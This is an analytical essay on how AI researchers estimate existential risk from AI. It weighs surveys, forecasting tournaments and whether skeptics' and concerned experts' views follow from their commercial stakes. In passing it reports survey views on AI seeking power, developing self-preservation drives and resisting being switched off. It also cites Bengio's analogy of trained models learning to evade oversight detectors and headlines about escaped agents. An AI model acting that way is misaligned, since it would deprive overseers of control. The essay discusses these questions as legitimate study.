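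Grace and colleagues report a more extreme case from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament produced the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor criticized. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were far lower if they first saw the odds of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues suggest that researchers who work with numbers every day may give steadier estimates. They also argue that more examples of rare risks probably wouldn't lower the answers drastically, because respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher answers. That doesn't follow, since someone can think about AI for years without comparing a 5% estimate with the odds of an asteroid strike.

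A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers seems to contradict all of this. The team asked respondents to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI, rather than to estimate a probability, and only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. They argued that earlier surveys, by asking for predictions, hid how uncertain researchers are and how widely they differ.

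The 3% does not mean that the other 97% are skeptics. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, yet most pay for fire insurance. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ruining humanity decades from now, and is certain that it is spreading lies today, could reasonably name misinformation as their biggest concern.

In a third format, used in the 2024 round, respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and they could rate as many as they liked highly. About 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a very powerful AI with badly set goals. So the share of researchers who count as worried about existential risk is 3% when they can name one worry, 46% when they can endorse a scenario from a list, and 51% when the test is a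 probability of at least 10%.

The convergence claim depends on experts who think the risk deserves priority now, and none of these formats measures that exactly. The nearest evidence comes from questions in the 2023 round about Russell's version of the alignment problem. About 54% of respondents called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many of the researchers who gave a 10% chance of disaster may therefore not think the risk deserves priority now.

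### An estimate of the share of skeptics

No survey has asked researchers whether they consider the risk negligible, so their number has to be estimated from the lowest answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the general question asked in 2023. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. If the fifth percentile is zero, at least one in twenty researchers answered that there is no risk.

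Grace and colleagues report the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which allows a better estimate. On the general question it was 19 percentage points. The median was 5%, so the 25th percentile lies between 0% and 5%, and the 75th between 19% and 24%. Since people answer in round numbers, the most likely values are 1% and 20%. On the question about loss of control the gap was 29 points, which fits 1% and 30%. Both gaps were unchanged from 2022, so about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less in both years.

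On the question with the 100-year limit, the lower and upper quartiles were 19.9 points apart, which fits 0.1% and 20%. About a quarter of that group apparently put the risk over that period at 0.1% or lower. Most people would call that negligible, though LeCun's figure is at least ten times lower.

A broader definition of skeptic includes more researchers. On the question about long-run impact, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so about 42% gave it less. But someone who gave it 4% is hardly a skeptic, since few people would board a plane with a 4% chance of crashing.

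The best estimate from the 2023 answers is therefore that about one in four researchers gave a probability of 1% or less. That is roughly 330 of the 1,321 people who answered the general question, while at least 540 gave 10% or more. Concerned researchers outnumber skeptics by about five to three in this group, whereas applying the loose rule to famous names gave ten skeptics and three concerned experts.

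The estimate could be wrong because it depends on the views of people who never replied. If half of them were skeptics, the share of skeptics among everyone invited would be about 46%. If only an eighth were, it would be 14%. The surveys also can't count skeptics who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think no one can give a defensible probability of extinction. In 2023, 2,637 people answered one of the three extinction questions, which is practically everyone who finished the survey, so any respondent who held this view must have entered a number anyway.

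Other questions suggest a smaller group of firm skeptics. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. 10.7% said "almost entirely", and another 44% said "to a large extent". So more than half thought these concerns came largely from misunderstanding, yet more than half of those surveyed also saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. Researchers can hold both views if they think the public is afraid of the wrong thing.

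Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the most recent figure, from a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9, 2026. Asked whether an AI able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. The poll is small, a "major risk" may fall well short of extinction, and respondents answered after a month of headlines about Coxon and escaped agents. Still, 7.8% is close to the 10.7% of 2023.

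### How far ordinary researchers share the famous skeptics' reasons

LeCun's technical opinion is far more widely shared than his conclusion. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers, only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). In the Cybernews poll, which used a less demanding definition, 52.4% still said that general intelligence required a fundamental breakthrough.

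Doubts about today's methods don't naturally lead to doubts about existential risk, since most researchers have doubts about the methods but most are not skeptics about the risk. One reason may be that a breakthrough could still come, which applies to LeCun too.

Opinion is more evenly split on whether machines will seek power. In the 2023 round, respondents judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not, which fits LeCun's argument that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. But 82% thought it likely or very likely that the systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is closer to Russell's coffee robot than to LeCun's obedient planner. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and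 control will emerge in advanced AI, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved system.

Field also asked whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 43% agreed. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These respondents think the risks are exaggerated but still worth attention, and it would be a mistake to assign them to either camp based on one answer.

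### Why the least familiar are the least concerned

To learn what causes the disagreement, Field also measured how well his respondents knew the ideas of AI safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about a tenth answered. He also included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

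The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and they think the risks are overstated. Those in the second see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Ng, with his remark about hammers, fits the first cluster well. LeCun fits neither, since he wants to build machines that pursue objectives and expects to control them. With only 111 respondents, a smaller group with his combination of views would be easy to miss.

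People in the "tool" cluster knew less about safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, or had only heard the name. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among those who knew it, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, against 41% of the rest. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% believed that people can always turn AI off, against 41% of the rest.

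The apparently large differences come from small groups. About 23% of respondents, at most 26 people, knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% is about four of them. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, a researcher might see no problem with off switches because she has never read the argument about them, and she would worry more if she did. Her low estimate of the risk would then be weak evidence, because she hasn't considered the argument she seems to reject.

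The causation could also run the other way. People who already fear AI may seek out papers on the danger, while people who think the fear is silly don't bother. If so, the pattern doesn't count against the skeptics, just as an atheist's ignorance of theology doesn't refute atheism. The sample's safety researchers, fewer than a dozen, fit this explanation well. They know the vocabulary because of their job, and many presumably chose the job because they were worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. A few people whose answers differ that much from the rest can produce much of a weak correlation.

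In a small experiment within his study, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge creates concern, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per text.

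Grace and colleagues also found, in a much larger sample, that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it. Both explanations fit that result equally well. To tell them apart, someone would have to follow a group of researchers for years and record what each one read and when they changed their minds.

Field's finding that less concerned respondents knew less about AI safety concepts doesn't justify dismissing the famous skeptics. LeCun answered Russell's argument point by point, and Mitchell built part of her case on Bostrom's. The finding does weaken the anonymous skeptics' answers as evidence, but lack of knowledge also weakens the answers of respondents who report a risk. Someone who gives a 10% estimate without having heard of instrumental convergence hasn't thought the matter through either. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly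 less than the others about the mathematics and engineering of machine learning.

### Forecasters who heard the arguments and stayed skeptical

The closest thing to a test of what prolonged exposure does is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They first forecast alone, then discussed their estimates in teams. Few changed their minds about extinction by AI. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

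In a follow-up published in 2024, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts on the subject, gave a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the skeptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, which are questions that events will settle within a few years and whose answers would change someone's mind. Neither group moved much, and one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

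The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Asked whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. This outcome is broader than existential risk, but the skeptics put the chance of catastrophe this century at only about one in a thousand, so their skepticism is mainly about timing.

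These studies provide little evidence about skeptical AI researchers. The low medians in both come from superforecasters, who are generalists and made up most of the skeptical side of the 2024 project. The 0.12% figure therefore doesn't show that AI experts dismiss the danger. The skeptics in that project spent weeks with the best arguments that concerned experts could offer and still disagreed, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain their view. Open Philanthropy, the main EA-linked funder, paid for the work, which makes it harder to suspect that the organizers wanted the skeptics to hold out.

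### The field compared with the movement's leaders

If worried researchers were repeating the opinion of the effective altruism movement, their estimates should resemble those of its leaders. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed their invitees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

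The median in the AI Impacts survey was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, with means of about 16% and 18%. The comparison with the summit survey isn't exact, because the summit's question stopped at 2100 and AI Impacts' general question had no time limit, which should have made the researchers' figure higher. The summit survey is also fourteen months newer, and opinions may have shifted. Still, the median among people who had chosen to work on the danger was two and a half to five times the median among ordinary researchers, so most researchers have not simply adopted the leaders' number.

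Survey respondents may have taken some of their views from the public debate. The 2023 survey followed that spring's two open letters on AI risk, and many respondents must have read about them. A researcher who had never considered the question before then might have settled on 5% because it seemed a moderate figure between LeCun's position and that of the letters.

Published estimates can also shape later ones. Kauk put the exact wording of the 2023 survey's general question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models are unlikely to be making independent judgments and may convey a consensus that people don't have. Researchers read the same headlines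 about what the median expert thinks, so a respondent who answered 10% in 2024 could have been giving her own view or repeating an estimate she had read.

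## Checking the skeptics for shared causes

Ordinary researchers may borrow their estimates from headlines, and famous skeptics may have borrowed something too, from one another or from the places where they work. Critics of the worried researchers have a ready suspect in effective altruism (EA). The skeptics have no single movement behind them, but at least seven influences could have pushed several of them toward the same answer:

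- employment at a large technology company (LeCun, Ng, Kapoor, Chollet, Gebru)
- ownership of an AI business (LeCun, Ng)
- commitment to open models (LeCun, Ng)
- an engineer's distrust of speculation (LeCun, Ng, Brooks)
- memory of earlier cycles of hype (LeCun, Mitchell)
- priority for harms that AI causes now (Mitchell, Bender, Gebru)
- hostility to EA (LeCun, Gebru)

Contact with an influence does not show that it formed a skeptic's opinion. Half of the ten skeptics, for example, have worked for a technology giant, but one of them, Gebru, left Google in a dispute and has attacked the industry ever since. Hinton, who is worried about existential risk, worked at Google for almost as long as LeCun worked at Meta.

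Memory of past AI hype is an unusual shared cause because the hype really happened. LeCun told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, that AI researchers have long been too optimistic about when machines would overtake people, and Mitchell gives the same history. If two experts agree because both know about the same failed forecasts, their agreement has a factual basis, but it should count as one piece of evidence. Hinton lived through the same disappointments and still became worried.

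Engineers also draw on real experience. They have seen many faults eventually get fixed, so they naturally expect the same of AI. Ng wants the industry to work on "practical engineering problems", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says that safety is "an engineering problem, not a legal one", according to Asianet Newsable.

Prioritizing present harms can lead people to deny existential risk for moral rather than financial reasons. LeCun told Axios that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. Anyone who believes that has a reason to dismiss the risk more confidently in public than in private. A worried researcher who thinks the public is ignoring the risk has a reason to sound more certain of it.

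### What LeCun and Ng stand to gain

A stake is money, position or reputation that an expert gains or loses depending on which view prevails. LeCun joined New York University in 2003 and Meta in 2013, according to his World Economic Forum profile. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

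Ng has held more positions. Most of the dates below come from Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which profiles the company's directors. The last column is an inference about each position, not something either man has said.

| Person | Position | Dates | Opinion that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Meta, head of AI research, then chief AI scientist | 2013–2025 | Open models are safe to release |
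| LeCun | AMI Labs, executive chairman | Since he left Meta | LLMs are a dead end |
| Ng | Google Brain, founding lead | 2011–2012 | AI research deserves support |
| Ng | Coursera, co-founder, now chairman | Since 2012 | New skills are worth paying for |
| Ng | Baidu, chief scientist | 2014–2017 | AI should develop freely |
| Ng | DeepLearning.AI, founder (courses on AI) | Since 2017 | AI skills are worth paying for |
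| Ng | LandingAI, founder (software that interprets images) | Since 2017 | Businesses should adopt AI |
| Ng | AI Fund, managing general partner (builds start-ups) | Since 2018 | Start-ups need cheap models |
| Ng | Amazon, director | Since April 2024 | Pulls both ways |
| Ng | AI Aspire, managing partner (advice on AI strategy) | Since July 2025 | Businesses should adopt AI |

Ng's seat on Amazon's board gives him incentives both for and against skepticism because of Amazon's ties to Anthropic. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic when he joined the board, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon adds Andrew Ng, a leading voice in artificial intelligence*. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, calculated that Amazon's 14.6% was worth about $161 billion at the offering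 price. Amazon's shares carry no vote. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, regardless of how much computing it uses.

Ng says that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to impress investors. If he is right, the tactic has helped enrich Amazon, where he is a board member, so on that point he speaks against the company's interest. But Amazon also rents out computing power and sells its own AI models, and a general slowdown in AI would hurt both businesses.

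Ng's personal share of Amazon's Anthropic holding is small. Fintool, a financial data service, lists a grant of 5,952 stock units in April 2024, worth about $1.11 million. Amazon has roughly 10.7 billion shares, so the grant is a claim on about $90,000 of the Anthropic holding. The companies he founded almost certainly matter more to him. Amazon tells its shareholders that his experience helps the board oversee risks related to AI, so he also has a professional duty to get the question right.

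Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor disclose much less, apparently because they have fewer interests to declare. Kapoor once worked at Facebook, but all three are known mainly for academic research, and none is known to run or own an AI company. All three have written popular books that warn against exaggerated claims about AI, so their reputations would suffer if the boldest forecasts came true. Biographies seldom list every grant, so the acknowledgments of a paper could still name a funder that they omit.

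### Whether the opinion came before the stake

Five questions help distinguish a stake that caused an expert's opinion from one that merely accompanies it. Did the expert hold the view before acquiring the stake? Did the view change when the stake ended? Does the stake favor this exact claim? Do people without the stake agree, and for the same reasons? Are experts who are concerned about AI risk judged fairly by the same questions?

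LeCun's best-known case against existential risk, the 2019 essay with Zador, appeared six years after he joined Meta, so the dates don't rule out Meta's influence. His case against LLMs, however, predates his company, AMI Labs. He published his alternative design in 2022 and called LLMs "doomed" in 2023, while Meta was investing heavily in them. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he told a conference in July 2026 he had left Meta to build world models. AMI Labs therefore looks like a result of his views, much as Russell's grant from Open Philanthropy looks like a result of Russell's views.

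Ng compared killer robots to overpopulation on Mars in 2015, when he worked for Baidu. He had already led a team at Google and co-founded Coursera, so he has no recorded view from before he had a financial interest in technology. His seat on Amazon's board is easier to rule out as a cause of his skepticism, because he joined in April 2024. He had already told a US Senate forum in 2023 that extinction warnings were science fiction meant to shape regulation, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

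### What happened when people left, and when one stayed

LeCun's departure from Meta is the closest thing to a test of whether his employer shaped his views on AI risk. If Meta had been the reason he wasn't worried, he might have sounded different a year later, but he didn't. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI will improve gradually, in one field after another, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule people. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also quotes him as saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

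On one point he had become more reassuring. In 2023 he said that LLMs "are not controllable", but in Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. The two remarks don't quite contradict each other, because preventing dangerous answers is narrower than controlling a model. Still, if his employer had been pressing him to defend its LLMs, he would probably have become harsher about them after he left.

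The experiment is flawed because LeCun moved straight from one stake in AI to another. He has not been a pure academic since 2013.

The public learned how worried Geoffrey Hinton was about AI only after he resigned from Google in 2023. His case suggests that working for a large company can keep people from voicing concern, even if nobody forbids them to speak. It doesn't show how long he had been worried, because ChatGPT had come out only months before and he may have changed his mind around the time he resigned. Either way, the silence of people who still work at such companies is poor evidence that they see no danger.

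On November 22, 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving. He found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over AI systems that improve themselves without limits (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of the company's model. LeCun, formerly Meta's most senior AI scientist, posted an attack on Amodei the same day, accusing him of exaggerating the dangers of AI.

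People who work for Meta evidently don't all share one opinion, but Wang's warning required little of the company. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. In a follow-up quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang praised Meta for delaying its Muse model by months and said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants every laboratory to spend most of its computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improving AI. That would suit a company with billions of users. Wang may be sincere, but his case shows that a warning, like a denial, can be compatible with a company's interests.

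### Whether the stake favors the exact claim

A stake explains an opinion best when it rewards only that opinion. Huang comes closest to having such a stake. According to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, he told an interviewer that there is "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday and suspected the people who warn of it of "ulterior reasons". His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that many large AI companies train on, so a general slowdown would probably cut its sales. But he isn't an AI researcher or one of the ten skeptics, so his stake doesn't count against their independence.

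LeCun's views match his commercial interests only loosely. AMI Labs gains when customers believe, as he says, that LLMs will stall. It would gain even more if they believed that LLMs might kill everyone while his own machines were safe by design. He has never made that argument, although his published views would support most of it. He also opposes a slowdown in LLM training, which would give a small rival like AMI Labs time to catch up.

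Open models fit better as a shared cause, and they connect LeCun and Ng more closely than anything else on the list. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, observed that in September 2026 the makers of the leading Western models largely supported a slowdown, while people who favor open models were much less keen. Meta gave away its Llama models, and start-ups like those that AI Fund builds can save a lot of money by using a free model.

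Even so, a commitment to open models only requires opposing certain rules. Someone could put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and still think that restricting open models would increase it by leaving a few companies in charge. Calling the danger science fiction is a further step, and a stake in open models may encourage it, because a rule is easier to fight if the problem it addresses doesn't exist.

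### Whether people without the stake agree

Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the extinction scenario, and they don't work for AI companies. The survey respondents were mostly academics, and about a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less in 2023. Financial stakes therefore can't explain skepticism in general.

But the skeptics without a company reach a milder conclusion. Mitchell says the sharp disagreement among experts shows how uncertain the future is, and Narayanan counts existential threats among valid worries. LeCun puts the chance below 0.01%, and Ng calls the idea ridiculous. These two have the largest AI businesses of the six skeptics who pass the strict test, and their denials are the firmest. Six people are far too few to prove a pattern, and LeCun and Ng may be firmer because people who build AI know more about it. A cautious reader could give nearly full weight to what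 all six agree on and discount LeCun and Ng's extra confidence.

The skeptics also give different reasons, and a single cause would more naturally produce a single argument. Some people reach a similar conclusion from politics very different from LeCun's and Ng's. After Wang's post, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "the risk isn't the software" but the "technofascists" who control it, and that superintelligence isn't coming, according to Common Dreams. Bender and Gebru distrust the companies in much the same way. The same influence is unlikely to lead one person to defend Meta's right to release models and another to denounce Meta.

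### The same tests on concerned experts

Bengio has the same kind of stake as LeCun. He is co-president and scientific director of his nonprofit, LawZero, whose pitch is that companies train AI the wrong way and that a safer way exists. Donors have more reason to support it if they believe his warnings. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he compares current training to rewarding drivers for speed and then trying to catch them with detectors, which clever drivers learn to spot. He compares his alternative to a driver who believes that God is always watching.

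Yoshua Bengio's concern became public two years before LawZero existed, so the nonprofit didn't cause it. He also told CBS News that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier. An admission like that hurts a famous scientist's reputation, and people seldom invent stories that make them look bad.

| Expert and stake | View older than the stake? | After the stake ended | Does the stake favor the exact claim? | Do people without it agree? |
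|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, Meta | Unclear | Same view | Partly, through open models | Yes, but less firmly |
| LeCun, AMI Labs | Yes | Stake continues | It favors doubts about LLMs | Yes, about LLMs |
| Ng, his own companies | Older than most of them | Stakes continue | Partly, through open models | Yes, but less firmly |
| Ng, Amazon | Yes | Stake continues | Pulls both ways | Yes, but less firmly |
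| Hinton, Google | Unclear | Spoke out | No, it favored silence | Yes |
| Bengio, LawZero | Yes | Stake continues | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Stake continues | Disputed | Yes |

Everyone in the table has a possible source of bias. Someone who dismisses LeCun because he runs an AI company has to dismiss Amodei for the same reason and scrutinize Bengio too. The concerned experts do slightly better than the skeptics on timing, since Bengio and Amodei were both worried before they had organizations to promote.

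### The charge of regulatory capture

The skeptics have their own theory about motives. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by established companies so that the rules hold back their competitors. Applied to AI, the theory runs as follows:

1. A company spends billions of dollars training a model and sells access to it.
2. A competitor or a research group publishes a nearly equal model that anyone can use for free.
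3. The company persuades officials that powerful AI might destroy humanity.
4. Officials demand licenses and audits, or forbid the release of models that nobody can monitor.
5. The rich company can afford to comply and the free model disappears.

Ng made most of this argument in New Delhi in October 2026, where he called a free rival "a huge competitive threat", according to NDTV Profit. He added two simpler motives, publicity and fundraising. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of the companies' stock market debuts. The investor Steve Eisman, who profited from the 2008 financial crisis, thinks the companies have realized that nothing protects their business and are trying to "manufacture a crisis", as Asianet Newsable reported. The R Street Institute, a think tank, describes capture as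 a general risk of AI safety legislation but doesn't accuse the people who propose it of bad faith.

LeCun wrote in his November 22 post that Amodei had hyped the dangers ever since OpenAI's GPT-2 model of 2019 so that governments would outlaw open models and "he would stay in control". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing in Arabic script. NDTV noted that historians question parts of that story and that Arabic printing took place in Aleppo in 1706.

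Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that once somebody releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "It's entirely out of your hands." In July 2026 he said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Both statements can be true and LeCun can still have a point, because a rule against releasing only the most dangerous models would spare most open models but stop the ones that compete with Anthropic's best. According to NDTV's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led, the leading open models trail the closed ones by less than a year, so blocking their release would be valuable to Anthropic.

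The same report also gives the case for caution: nobody can recall a released model, and users can remove its safeguards. A rule that is useful to Anthropic can also be good for the public.

The accusers also disagree about what the warnings do for business. Ng calls the fear "great PR", while LeCun told Forlini in October that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In that interview LeCun also called Amodei "completely deluded", and seven weeks later he accused him of a scheme to stay in control. If Amodei is deluded, he believes his warnings. He could also want control, but the two accusations need different evidence, and LeCun has offered little for either beyond Amodei's connections and policy views.

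Investors in Anthropic's stock offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion about ten weeks after its head of alignment science put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. As Ng would expect, the warnings didn't frighten investors off. But the company's fast-growing sales would have attracted them without any talk of doom, so the offering doesn't settle the matter.

### Scott Alexander's reply

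Alexander answered the charge on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would make an incredibly dumb corporate plot.

Alexander's first argument relies on the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, in which 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. The survey is good evidence that many academics are worried, but its sample includes too few company researchers to show that academics are "just as" worried as they are. Alexander also writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which has been true of Hinton only since he left Google.

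The dates in his second argument are the strongest part of the reply, because all three men were discussing the danger before they had AI companies to protect. In October 2013, Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the danger. Amodei didn't work in technology then, and he founded his company in 2021. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business, and later agreed to give $10 million to research on the problem. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

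The records that clear Amodei of a commercial motive also connect him to Yudkowsky and to the EA-linked 80,000 Hours, whose podcast he appeared on in 2017. They are evidence that he is sincere, but they weaken the case that he is an independent expert, as the convergence claim requires.

Early sincerity also doesn't rule out later self-interest. In the same 2015 essay, Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and most founders see themselves as the good guys. Someone who sincerely believes that the technology is deadly and that he is the safest person to control it will ask for the same rules as a cynic who wants a monopoly. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers and preachers who both wanted the law to keep liquor shops shut.

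The political response gives some support to Alexander's view that the plot would be dumb. Common Dreams reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence and temporarily pause work on advanced AI. A company that wanted a licensing system to keep out competitors could instead end up with a law against its main project. That makes promoting fear a risky commercial strategy, though companies sometimes take such risks.

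Some people who worry about AI think their own side has neglected regulatory capture. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at leading laboratories, wrote in a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe* that supporters of regulation against existential risk hadn't thought very much about how capture might make the risk worse. He treats capture as a danger to good policy, which it can be whether or not the threat is real. Even if proved, the charge of capture would be a reason to write the rules carefully, but it wouldn't change the probability of catastrophe.

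### Hostility to effective altruism

A dislike of EA could also lead people who have never met to agree. Someone who thinks a movement is foolish may reject its best-known belief along with the rest. LeCun told Forlini that EA is "super toxic" and that its followers in the AI labs suffer from "paranoia". He noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. A 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traces the pursuit of superhuman AI to a cluster of ideologies, including EA, and links them to eugenics.

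LeCun's dislike of EA seems to follow from his opinion of the risk. His 2019 argument was about evolution and the design of machines, and it doesn't depend on EA. If he thinks the danger is imaginary, he will naturally think people who organize their careers around it are paranoid. Gebru's case is harder to interpret because she criticizes the ideology and the forecasts together.

Several others show no such hostility. Ng said in 2023 that he respected many of the people who signed the extinction statement, and Narayanan is glad somebody is researching the threat.

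The timing of an opinion has mattered more since September 2026. Forlini writes that the general public barely knew about EA until the Coxon affair, and that within weeks the president's allies were using it as a term of abuse. Anyone who first dismissed AI risk after that may have been choosing a political side. Nearly all of the ten skeptics had taken their positions by 2024, when hostility to EA brought no such political benefit.

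### Why a motive weakens testimony but doesn't refute an argument

A motive changes how strongly a statement counts as evidence. Suppose a disinterested expert would call AI safe 80% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it were dangerous. Her reassurance is then four times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, which gives it a likelihood ratio of four. Now suppose the owner of an AI company would call AI safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 76% of the time if it were dangerous. His reassurance has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, so it should shift a listener's view very little.

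If Huang would deny the risk whether or not it was real, the likelihood ratio is exactly one and his denial isn't evidence either way. A suspicious motive never turns a reassurance into evidence of danger, so people who become more worried when they hear his denial are making a mistake.

The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for LeCun or Ng, but the five tests help us guess at them. LeCun's opinion stayed the same after he left Meta, which suggests that his job didn't explain it, so his ratio should rise toward that of a disinterested expert. Ng's position on open models suits his start-ups, so his ratio should fall a little on that subject and less on others.

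None of this applies to an argument that a reader can check. LeCun's formula for compounding errors wrongly assumes that a model can't repair its mistakes. His reply to Russell, that a large enough penalty stops the robot from pressing the button, is correct. Both judgments hold no matter who pays him, so the fact that he runs a company is no reason to reject either argument.

A motive can still affect which arguments a person makes. An expert with a stake may make several true points and leave out another that would undermine them, so readers should look for what is missing. For instance, Ng's comparison with aviation is accurate, but it leaves out that the engineers survived the crashes.

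Much of what skeptics and concerned experts say is more than a bare assertion but less than a proof. When LeCun says that engineers will build adequate safeguards in time, or Bengio says that they won't, readers can't verify the claim by working it out themselves. Both are asking readers to trust their judgment, and the best check on that judgment is how their earlier forecasts turned out.

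## Comparing both sides' predictions with events

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the ordinary way, because no one would be alive to score a correct one, and survival until then proves very little. Suppose Hubinger is right that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, and that the risk is spread evenly. Humanity would then have about a 99% chance of surviving any one year, while someone who thinks the risk is zero would put that chance at 100%. Surviving a year is therefore almost no evidence for either view over the other.

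Experts on both sides have also made smaller forecasts, some with dates. A forecast is useful here if both sides would agree on whether it came true, and if its author relies on it, or something like it, in an argument about risk. A reader can then ask which part of the author's case fails if the forecast does. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to skip a hike because it will rain and because he has a sprained ankle. If it doesn't rain, she was wrong about the weather, but he should still rest the ankle.

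| Forecast | Date | Outcome by late 2026 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: a model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with the table under it | 2022 | Wrong by 2023 | Weakens his claim that text teaches too little |
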